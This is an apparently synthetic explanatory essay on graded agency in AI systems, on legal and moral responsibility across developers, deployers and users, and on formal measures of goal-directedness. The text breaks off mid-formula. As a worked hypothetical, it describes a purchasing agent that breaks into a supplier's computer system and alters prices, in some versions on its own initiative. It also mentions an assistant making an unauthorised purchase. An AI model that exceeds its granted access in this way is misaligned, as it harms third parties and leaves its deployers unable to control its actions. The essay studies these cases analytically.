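# Degrees of agency in AI systems and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and AI agents

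## Who stands behind an AI agent, and what it means to be responsible

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through several steps and acts on other systems. A language model by itself takes in text and returns text, and a person decides what to do with the result. An agent also has tools to search the web, send messages, change files and spend money. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) illustrates the difference with two requests. Someone who asks a model to draft an email still has to decide whether to send it. Someone who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference may hear nothing more until the agent has compared airlines, entered the card details and bought the ticket.

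AI agents vary in how independently they work. When one causes harm, people, courts and legislators often treat its independence as a reason to shift responsibility from one party to another. A company may argue that the software acted by itself, and a customer may reply that the company built it to do so. Both may be partly right, because the harm can result from steps that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. Judging such arguments requires knowing who the parties are and what each means by "responsible".

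### The chain from developer to agent

The developer builds or trains the model, and its training choices shape what the model can do and how it tends to behave for all later users. The deployer is the business or public body that uses the system in its own work. It decides what tasks the agent gets, which accounts and tools it can reach, and when a human has to approve a step. The user gives the agent its instructions in a particular case. A shopkeeper who works alone may be both deployer and user. The recipient, a term from *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), is a person or organisation that experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it.

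Real chains are longer. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, places platform providers, tool suppliers and makers of finished applications between the model's developer and the deployer. The names for these roles also vary. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "provider" develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" only for the firm between the developer and the user that adapts a model to a particular use. A retailer that buys a finished agent is therefore a deployer under the Act but a user in their terms.

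These roles depend on what a party did in a given event, so a company's role can change from one event to the next. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which applies the Act's definitions to recorded AI incidents, counts a provider that tests its own system before release as that system's deployer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that a business becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system falls into the Act's high-risk class. The original provider must then help the business comply, for instance by disclosing known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in that way.

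The parties differ as much in what they know as in what they control. Reed and colleagues write that developers know the limitations and typical failures of their models but not how anyone will use them. The firms between developers and users often have less technical skill than the developer, yet they adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. Users know best what they want from the system but may not know about defects already found further up the supply chain. Some of this ignorance exists because companies keep information about their products confidential. More disclosure would not remove all of it, because some risks arise only once someone connects a model to particular tools and uses it in a particular setting. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate these risks.

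This is partly a change from older AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes single-purpose systems that the developer and deployer often created together, so both could know or at least foresee the possible harms. More parties shape a general-purpose model. Once another company has trained it further on its own data or built it into a larger product, nobody can cleanly separate who is responsible for which part of its behaviour.

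Control overlaps too, since several parties may be able to prevent the same harm. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the time of GPT-4, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The company running the assistant could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have declined to give purchasing power to a system with known faults, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and Shavit and colleagues warn that the blame may end up with a party that could not reasonably have prevented the outcome.

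An agent can be controlled in ways the user can't see, so a purchase that looks like the agent's own odd choice may be somebody's business decision. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a shopping agent told to find an item for less than $500. It finds one at $425 and another at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that a developer can build in such a preference through standing instructions and connections to other software that a user never sees.

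The agent itself comes last in the chain. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what it can do with its tools and permissions) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal). An agent with access to every bank account in a company but a fixed script to follow has a large action-space and little autonomy. Reed and colleagues also distinguish choosing a goal from choosing the means to it, and hold that present agents choose only the means. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, are slightly more cautious, saying that for now humans specify "mostly" all the goals, while the systems form sub-goals and carry out plans. An agent can also hand parts of its work to other agents. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interviewed by Farrar (2026) in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a task that spreads across thousands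 of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided each step.

### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing money

"Responsible" has several meanings, and a dispute about AI can go wrong because the parties are using different ones. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The three senses that matter most here are causal responsibility (what made the harm happen), moral responsibility (who deserves blame for it) and legal liability (who must pay or face punishment).

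Porter and colleagues use the NESS test for causation, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. If a lit match and dry grass were together enough to start a fire, and neither would have been enough alone, both are causes. A developer, a deployer, a user and an agent can all be causes of one loss, because the test does not single out a main cause. Storms and software can be causes as well as people.

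Moral responsibility takes more than causing an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that a young child can cause an accident without being the sort of agent whom anyone should blame. It also describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that this person is to blame. According to Porter and colleagues, a morally responsible actor must have caused the outcome, been able in practice to choose not to (the control condition), and been able to foresee the consequences (the knowledge condition). To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that people expect from one another.

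Control and knowledge are divided among different parties in the chain, so some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap", where someone seems to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Porter and colleagues' framework assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI systems cannot be morally responsible because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Philosophers have long disputed what "could have acted otherwise" means, including for humans.

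Legal liability can lead to compensation, a court order or punishment, according to *What's my role?* (2024). Criminal liability normally requires forbidden conduct and a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Civil law settles claims between parties, usually for money. Liability and blame often coincide, but either can exist without the other. Someone who cruelly lets down a friend may deserve blame but owe nothing in law, while a manufacturer may owe large damages for a defect it took every reasonable step to avoid.

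The manufacturer's position depends on which kind of liability applies. Fault liability requires proof of carelessness, recklessness or intent. Its most common form in English-speaking legal systems is negligence. To establish negligence, the injured party must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm lay within the scope of the duty.

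Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. Liability for defective products usually works this way. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that American courts recognise defects in design, manufacture and warnings, and that a person harmed by a product can claim against any party in the supply chain.

Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's wrong, typically an employer for an employee's. The employer can be liable without having done anything wrong, as long as the employee has. That requirement is hard to apply to an AI system, because it is not a legal person and has no legal duties to break.

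A developer and a deployer can also agree by contract who will bear which losses, and IMDA advises organisations to settle this in writing. But with few exceptions, contractual duties are owed only to the other parties to the contract, so an outsider who suffers harm will usually have to rely on one of the other routes.

### Agency and legal agency

In philosophy and computer science, agency is roughly the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Chai and Railton treat it as a cluster of capacities, each a matter of degree, including representing one's surroundings, planning and learning from results.

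In law, agency is a relationship between two people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of American law, says that it arises when one person, the principal, shows assent that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must act loyally and for the principal's benefit. It also gives the agent a power to affect the principal's legal relations (DeMott and Tan, 2025). For example, if an agent signs a lease for the principal and has authority to do so, the principal is bound by the lease.

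This kind of relationship and a capacity for action can each exist without the other. A burglar working alone plans, adapts and pursues a goal, but is nobody's legal agent. Someone with power of attorney who only signs one agreed document is a legal agent, even though the task requires almost no judgement.

The legal notion of agency resembles what happens with AI agents, especially when instructions are incomplete. Riedl and Desai describe a principal who tells a human agent to send a document by overnight mail for no more than $100. The agent may choose the courier, because the agent's authority covers what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. They think the resemblance fails here, because software does not agree to serve anyone, and nobody can recover $50 from it or threaten it with a penalty. Kolt (2026), in *Governing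 AI Agents*, still finds agency law useful, alongside the economic theory of principals and agents, for analysing the problems of delegating work to AI. One can use it this way without claiming that an AI agent is a legal agent.

### An example: the purchasing agent

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to buy its stock. Another company developed the agent's model. The retailer is the deployer, since it set up the agent and gave it a web browser, an email account and permission to place orders. The user is a purchasing manager on the retailer's staff who gives the agent instructions. The agent enters a supplier's computer system without permission and lowers the prices on file. The retailer's orders go through at the false prices, and the supplier loses $100,000 before anyone notices.

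The intrusion and the loss are the same in all three versions of the story, but the versions differ in where the goal and the means came from.

- The ordered intrusion: the manager tells the agent to break into the supplier's system and reduce the prices. The agent does it.
- The chosen means: the manager tells the agent only to cut the cost of stock. Nobody mentions the supplier's system, and the agent settles on the intrusion by itself.
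- The chosen goal: the manager asks the agent only to reorder goods at the listed price when they run low. Nobody has asked for savings. The agent takes up lower prices as a goal of its own and breaks in to get them.

The second version fits the usual description of an AI agent, in which, as Yao writes, the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". The third goes beyond what Reed and colleagues think such systems do. But the line between them is less sharp than the list suggests. If the manager had told the agent to keep the shelves full "and look after the budget", lower prices could be seen as either a goal the agent made up or a means to one it had been given.

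In every version, it is unknown whether the developer saw its model attempt intrusions during testing or whether the retailer had a simple way to confine the agent to placing orders, and either fact could matter to a claim of negligence.

The supplier wants its $100,000 back and may also want someone to blame. The example raises the questions of how much agency the system has in each version and how, if at all, that affects who must answer for the loss.

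## Agency as a matter of degree

One view is that the purchasing agent has no agency in any version of the story. According to the standard philosophical theory of action, which Donald Davidson developed from the 1960s onwards, to act is to do something intentionally and for a reason. The reason consists of a belief and a desire (or a similar favourable attitude), and these must cause the behaviour in the right way. Someone who walks to the corner shop because they want milk and believe the shop sells it is acting, but if they slip on the way, the slip is not an action. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, sees this clear line between action and mere behaviour as the theory's advantage. Under the theory, a system without beliefs, desires and intentions of its own merely behaves, however sophisticated it is.

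Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends a similar view about language models, arguing that a model's text is like a thermometer's reading. The reading is about the temperature only for the people who use the thermometer, so a thermometer with a wrong reading is only malfunctioning. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard, by contrast, is mistaken, because the thought means something to that person. Models usually generate each word partly at random, by sampling from a probability distribution, but in Keshet's view this makes them less predictable without making them choose anything.

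Part of this argument rests on an incomplete account of training. Keshet describes models that learn to predict the next piece of human text, with no sampling until training is over. Developers now also train reasoning models and agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model samples whole attempts at a task and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Its outputs then depend on which attempts succeeded as well as on what people have written. But this doesn't refute the claim Keshet mainly relies on, that the outputs mean nothing to the model.

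Even if Keshet is right, the all-or-nothing view puts a pocket calculator in the same category as software that breaks into a supplier's computers. The view also fits people imperfectly. Longin points out that much of what adults do each day is automatic, and that we credit children with agency before they have all the mental states the theory requires.

### From prediction to a ladder of agency

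Dennett's *True Believers* describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one predicts from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring without knowing what is inside it. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever would be rational. Someone playing chess against a computer can't trace its circuits, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen. For Dennett, to have beliefs and goals just is to be a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted in this third way.

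Describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires is more useful for some systems than for others. It works for a thermostat, but it adds little to a description of the switch. Dennett imagines gradually improving the thermostat by giving it more ways to detect that a room is cold and a choice of fuel suppliers. Talk of beliefs and desires becomes more useful with each addition, but no single step turns the device from something we merely treat as an agent into a real one.

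Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) define an agent as a system that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and they don't require it to have beliefs or desires. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether it meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider. For example, a spam filter may learn from the messages its user marks as junk. The user sees only the messages, and at that level the filter changes its own rules. An engineer who can also see the learning algorithm finds one fixed rule behind every change, so at the engineer's level the filter isn't adaptable.

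Floridi and Sanders concluded that artificial agents could be moral agents without having minds. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) responded by asking whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

Longin arranges the competing theories on one scale, with Davidson's, which has the strictest conditions, at the top. The theory at the bottom requires only that an agent be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by some goal or norm, so a living cell qualifies. The people who proposed this theory doubted that artificial systems qualify, but Longin argues that they all do, since each reduces errors, maximises a reward or carries out some other function.

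All AI systems therefore meet the lowest standard on the scale and none meet the highest, so Longin looks for steps in between. One candidate comes from research on how small children and apes track what others know. A system at this step would have to work out the goal of a movement, register which objects another agent has encountered, and expect that agent to act as if those objects were still where it last encountered them. Longin judged in 2020 that the common designs fell short of this.

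A single scale of agency works only if systems gain their capacities in the same order, and they don't always. For example, a chess engine plans further ahead than any toddler, but it doesn't track what anybody believes.

### Agency profiles

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, therefore describes a system by a profile of five dimensions.

A system is goal-directed in Dennett's minimal sense if it aims for some state in many kinds of situation and keeps to that state when disturbed, so that ascribing a goal to it helps to predict, understand or control what it does. The higher form of goal-directedness depends on how the system selects its behaviour. Under habitual control, it has learned which actions tend to be rewarded in which situations. Under goal-directed control, it separately represents each action's outcome and that outcome's value, and picks the action with the highest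 expected value. Experimenters can tell the two kinds of control apart in animals. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food repellent by pairing it with illness. If the rat then presses less, even before the lever has delivered any of the repellent food, it was acting on the value of the outcome, whereas a rat acting from habit would keep pressing.

The other dimensions concern how a system pursues its goals:

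- Autonomy is minimal if the system can start its own behaviour without a prompt. It is high if the system also relies more on learning than on what its designer built in, and can develop behaviours and goals that the designer did not intend.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's mediation. It is absent if a human has to carry out whatever the system suggests, low if the system acts while a human supervises, and high if it acts on the physical world without help or monitoring.
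- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another, over longer or shorter periods. Even the minimal form requires that the system has learned to value some things as steps towards others.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung's proposal is that a system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them accordingly.

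Goal-directedness is the minimum requirement for agency. Dung holds that a system without it scores zero on every other dimension of agency, since a robot that moves at random may be independent of people but isn't pursuing any goal.

Dung's definitions give roughly the following results for four systems. The chess engine taught itself by playing, and the chatbot has no tools.

| | Thermostat | Chess engine | Chatbot | Purchasing agent |
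|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at most | High, within chess | Minimal | Minimal or high |
| Autonomy | Minimal | Minimal | None | Minimal or high |
| Efficacy | High, over one variable | Low | None | Low or high |
| Planning | None | High, within chess | Minimal | Moderate |
| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed | Disputed |

The thermostat's efficacy is high because Dung's scale measures whether a system acts directly and unaided, not how much it can change, and a thermostat heats a real room without supervision. If one decides that ascribing a goal to the thermostat adds nothing, its whole column falls to zero. The chatbot and the purchasing agent can both write out reasons and revise them, but it is disputed whether those reasons drive their behaviour. The purchasing agent's efficacy depends on how closely somebody supervises it and on whether changing a live price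 file counts as acting on the world.

The agent's autonomy depends on what it can do, and the three versions of the break-in give different evidence of that. A profile describes a system's capacities, so the same software, with the same profile, could appear in all three. When the manager orders the intrusion, the agent shows that it can plan and carry one out. When the agent chooses the intrusion as a means, it shows that it can find a course of action that nobody described to it. Only the third version, in which the agent adopts lower prices as a goal of its own, gives evidence that it can form goals, which is part of high autonomy. The agent could also have that capacity in the first two versions.

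*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agency along four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5, and does not require humanlike mental states. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control, on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. Goal complexity runs from a single goal that a system pursues directly, through goals that it must break into many competing parts, to goals that it generates for itself. Generality runs from a single task, such as one game, to every mental task that humans can do.

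Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score combines how much a system can change with the kind of environment it acts in: simulated, mediated (where humans carry out its suggestions) or physical. A system that can only observe scores 0 in any environment. Otherwise, slight effects in a simulation score 1, and each step up on either scale adds a point. A system with slight effects in the physical world therefore scores 3, the same as one with substantial effects through human intermediaries. They accept that these weightings may need adjusting. The scheme also has no category for the purchasing agent's environment, because a supplier's price file is neither a simulation nor a physical object, and the agent can change it without a human.

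Another difficulty is that the top level of goal complexity covers both generating new goals and interpreting vague instructions. In the purchasing example, an agent that tries to save money is interpreting a vague instruction if the manager said "look after the budget", but generating a new goal if the manager said nothing about savings.

### Why "more of an agent" may have no answer

Dung defines one system as having more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This is a partial order, so some pairs of systems can't be ranked. The thermostat and the chess engine can't be, because the engine scores higher on planning and the thermostat scores higher on efficacy. The purchasing agent has more agency than the chatbot because it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on several.

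Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for four real systems, all of them several years old, show how often this happens.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Among the four systems, Claude ranks above AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 in agency, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. The other three pairs are unranked. Waymo, for example, scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy, the same on goal complexity, and lower on generality.

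One can force a ranking by weighting each dimension's score and adding up the results. Waymo's total minus Claude's is then the weight of autonomy plus the weight of efficacy, minus the weight of generality. With equal weights, Waymo ranks higher, by 14 points to 13. If generality has more weight than the other two combined, Claude ranks higher. The scores don't determine which weights to use. A safety inspector worried about harm that nobody is in a position to stop might care most about autonomy and efficacy, while an employer wondering which system could take over more office work might care most about generality. Adding the scores also treats the levels as equal steps, although they are only ranks. The gap between levels 3 and 4 of autonomy may be much larger or smaller than the same gap in generality.

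One AI agent can clearly be more autonomous than another, but the claim that it is "more of an agent" may be neither true nor false until someone specifies the purpose of the comparison.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a system's profile can change when somebody gives it new tools or puts it to a new use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, goes further and treats autonomy as something developers decide on. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without the user's involvement, and it names five levels after the user's role. For the retailer's purchasing agent they might look like this:

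- Operator: the manager plans and does the buying, and the agent helps when asked.
- Collaborator: the manager and the agent divide the work, and the manager can take over any part of it.
- Consultant: the agent plans and buys, and asks the manager for preferences and advice along the way.
- Approver: the agent works alone, and turns to the manager only when it gets stuck or before a consequential step.
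- Observer: the manager can read the activity log and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise intervene.

The model and its tools can be the same at all five levels. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. The essay describes an agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised all day as low in agency and high in autonomy. The Singapore framework similarly separates what an agent can access from how much it decides for itself.

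This makes "the agent acted autonomously" partly a statement about people, because somebody at the developer or the retailer decided that the purchasing agent would place orders without asking. The levels describe how the arrangement is intended to work, but practice can differ. An approver who clicks "yes" to everything is close to being an observer, and the essay lists this rubber-stamping as an open problem. An agent may also fail to recognise which steps are consequential enough to need approval.

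The essay's proposed test fits its definition less well. Evaluators would run an agent on a set of tasks without help, then repeat the tasks with increasing user involvement until the agent reached a chosen success rate. The least involvement it needed would set its level. But this measures the agent's capability to work alone. A developer might require an agent to ask permission even if it could succeed unaided. If the evaluators switched that requirement off for the unaided run, the test would put the agent at the observer level. To find the level the developer chose, evaluators would also have to watch when the agent asks for help in normal use.

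### Is there a minimum?

Critics may worry that graded accounts attribute some agency to everything. Chai and Railton do attribute the most basic kind of agency to a motion-sensitive light switch. Software developers use the word "agent" just as broadly. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) applies it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools, but notes that others require tool use, planning or some control over the sequence of steps.

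A property that comes in degrees can still have a minimum. In Dung's account, the minimum is some goal-directedness, which rules out tables and pocket calculators. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food identifies something they have in common. A simple thermostat has one mechanism that explains everything it does, so saying that it wants the room at 65 degrees unifies nothing further. The thermostat therefore fails the test, while the purchasing agent, which can pursue low prices by haggling, switching suppliers or breaking into a computer, probably passes.

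Keshet's threshold is much higher, and a system could not meet it through more planning or more tools. Someone who holds a graded account of agency can't show that this threshold is wrong, but can treat it as a condition for moral responsibility and still distinguish among the systems below it. Dung takes roughly this approach, setting aside moral agency as the special case of acting on moral reasons and defining all five dimensions without reference to consciousness.

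### Does it depend on who is looking?

Floridi and Sanders defined agency relative to a level of abstraction. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any account of agency must be relative in a similar way, because each of four common conditions for agency requires a prior choice by the observer.

Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a set of choices, which they call a reference frame. For a thermostat, one has to decide whether the system includes the heater, and which causes to consider before calling it the source of its own action. One also has to decide which goals count, because any behaviour fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. Finally, the thermostat adapts if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if one looks at the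 fixed rule behind the changes. The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof to later work.

A measurement can be useful even if it depends on a reference frame. A car's speed does, and police can still measure it because everyone uses the road as the frame. People agree less about which frame to use for agency. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose a frame that helps predict and explain behaviour, as Dennett's approach implies, but they don't settle the matter.

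Dennett argues that we describe something real when we attribute beliefs to people, even if their behaviour could be predicted without doing so. He imagines physicists from another planet who could predict every movement on Wall Street from its particles, without ever thinking of anyone as a buyer or seller. They would miss that a trader could have placed the same order by phone, in writing or with a nod, with the same effect on the market. Dennett holds that this pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it. Dung likewise takes minimal goal-directedness to consist in objective patterns of behaviour.

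This answers the claim that agency depends only on the observer. It leaves open where the observer should draw the system's boundary, and parties to a dispute may draw it where it suits them. The developer of the purchasing agent's model could define the system as the whole assembly of model, instructions, browser and permissions, which the retailer put together. The retailer could define it as the model alone, since the model came up with the break-in. Anyone who measures goal-directedness numerically has to fix the boundary first.

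### Agency as something people attribute

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, rather than a property that a system has in any amount. They argue that attributing agency is closely tied to holding someone to account, and they quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn: "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". On this view, one would determine whether an AI system is an agent by asking whether people blame or praise it, expect it to answer for what it did, and feel that it owes them anything or that they owe it something. They also ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect one back.

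Timaite and Castelle support this with a review of how AI researchers have defined agents. Six influential definitions from the 1990s all include control over behaviour and the ability to direct it towards a goal. Only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any element of accountability, which is an obligation to return favours. The definitions show that AI researchers could treat agency as a technical matter without asking who would answer for the results. They don't show how common this omission was, because Timaite and Castelle chose them as typical examples.

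Timaite and Castelle also see a commercial motive. If the public accepts that a product is an agent, some of the blame for its failures may move from the company to the product. They warn that giving AI agents legal personhood would allow "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability for what their products do. Their argument is about incentives, and they give no example of the tactic succeeding.

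Dung sets popular attributions aside because they often follow superficial features, such as how a robot looks. The social view also faces the difficulty that, if agency were whatever people attribute, a company could make its product an agent by persuading everyone that it was one, and it would be hard to say what was wrong with the persuasion. Timaite and Castelle can answer that the attribution is hollow unless someone has arranged for the product to be held to account. But the scheme they borrow from anthropology has two parts, accountability and "flexibility". Flexibility covers controlling behaviour, shaping it to an end and anticipating how others will react, which look much like the capacities that Dung and others try to grade.

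Capacities and social standing can therefore vary separately. A court could hold the retailer liable for the purchasing agent's break-in without deciding how well the software plans, which an engineer could measure before the court rules. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) similarly separates moral from legal agency, so that one can ask whether an AI system might count as an agent in law without assuming that it is a moral agent.

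## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

In Dung's account, a system without goal-directedness has no agency, so a reliable way to measure goal-directedness would help anyone who wants to grade AI agents. Such a measure could also matter in a dispute. The retailer whose purchasing agent broke into a supplier's computers might want to show that the agent was pursuing low prices as a goal of its own, while the model's developer might want to show that the agent was only doing what the retailer's staff had asked.

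There is no accepted test of how goal-directed a system is. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) survey ways of evaluating agents, with goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions, and report that the field has no agreed definition of "AI agent" and no standard set of evaluation methods. However, later work does build on a series of formal definitions published between 2018 and 2024. All of them start from Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that it makes sense to ascribe goals to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

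### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that links inputs to outputs. An "agent" takes whatever action best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. An observer starts by giving each explanation a probability of one half, watches what the system does, and updates with Bayes' rule. The result is

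P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle could react only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it, which still allows more than 100 trillion different rules. Treated as an agent, it could be heading for one of the four balloons. The method penalises the device explanation because its rules could produce almost any path, so it gives each particular path a low probability.

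The table lists the negative natural logarithms of A and D for some of the paths. A lower number means the explanation predicted the path better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
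| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes target partway (agents have one fixed goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Same path (agents may switch goals) | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

For the direct path, the odds are more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The long detour also counts as an agent's path, because that balloon is hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to get there.

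The two rows about changing targets describe the same path. The triangle looks like a device if the observer considers only agents with a single fixed goal, but almost certainly like an agent if the observer allows for agents that change their goals. The result in the last row also depends on which explanations are available. Neither the device nor the agent explanation predicts random movement well, but the method has no third option, so it classifies the triangle as probably a device.

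Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the water, but nobody would call it an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example to argue that Orseau's method could mistake an accidental success for the pursuit of a goal, because it considers only what a system actually does. The method also has trouble with very simple cases. If a system makes only one choice between two options, describing its goal can't be any shorter than describing what it did.

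Kenton and colleagues propose instead that agents are systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit passes, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

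The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. Heading right gets it the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and heading left 30% of the time. An experimenter can change the setup and let the mouse learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that is seeking the cheese should start heading left. If the ice instead becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, it should also head left, so that it usually ends up on the right. A mouse that turns right out of habit would keep heading right in both cases.

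Investigators could test the purchasing agent in the same way by building a copy of the supplier's system in which editing the price file does not change what the retailer pays, and telling the agent so. If the agent then does not edit the file, this suggests that it had been doing so to get cheaper goods. If it still breaks in, something else explains the behaviour.

By this test, a thermostat alone isn't an agent. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most software trained by reinforcement learning, because the policy no longer changes once training is over. Only the system that includes the training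 process counts as an agent. In these cases, much of the goal-directedness comes from the people and procedures that produced the machine.

This reasoning applies less clearly to agents built on language models. Kenton and colleagues point out that one can easily tell a human, in ordinary language, that an action now has different consequences. One can tell a language model the same thing, and it may change its plan mid-task without retraining, so such a system could pass the test without its developer's involvement.

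### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The mouse test gives a yes-or-no answer, but goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also object that the test's result can depend on how a researcher draws the diagram. Kenton's method requires the researcher to label some variables as "mechanisms", which set how the other variables behave. The method finds an agent in the mouse example only when these labels are included, although the causal structure is essentially the same without them.

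MacDermott and colleagues therefore define a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. In a slightly simplified notation, the definition is

MEG(π) = max over m in M of E [ Σ ( log m(D | Pa) − log (1/n) ) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the system's actual policy, given as the probability of each action in each situation.
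- D is a decision, Pa is the information available when the system makes it, and n is the number of options.
- M is a set of model policies for the goal being tested. For each average level of success that is possible, M contains the most random policy that achieves it.
- m is one of these model policies, and m(D | Pa) is the probability of the system's actual choice under m.
- Σ adds up the results for all the decisions, and E averages over the behaviour that π produces.
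- "max" means that the score uses whichever m predicts the system best.

The model policies are as random as possible ("maximum entropy") so that they assume nothing about the system except how successfully it pursues the goal. They cover every level of success, so a system doesn't have to be perfect to count as goal-directed. The term log (1/n) is the score of a blind guess, so a system that chooses at random gets zero.

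The simplest case is one choice between two actions, only one of which reaches the goal. The model policy that best predicts the system is then the one that picks the goal action equally often. For a system that picks it 90% of the time, the score with logarithms to base 2 is

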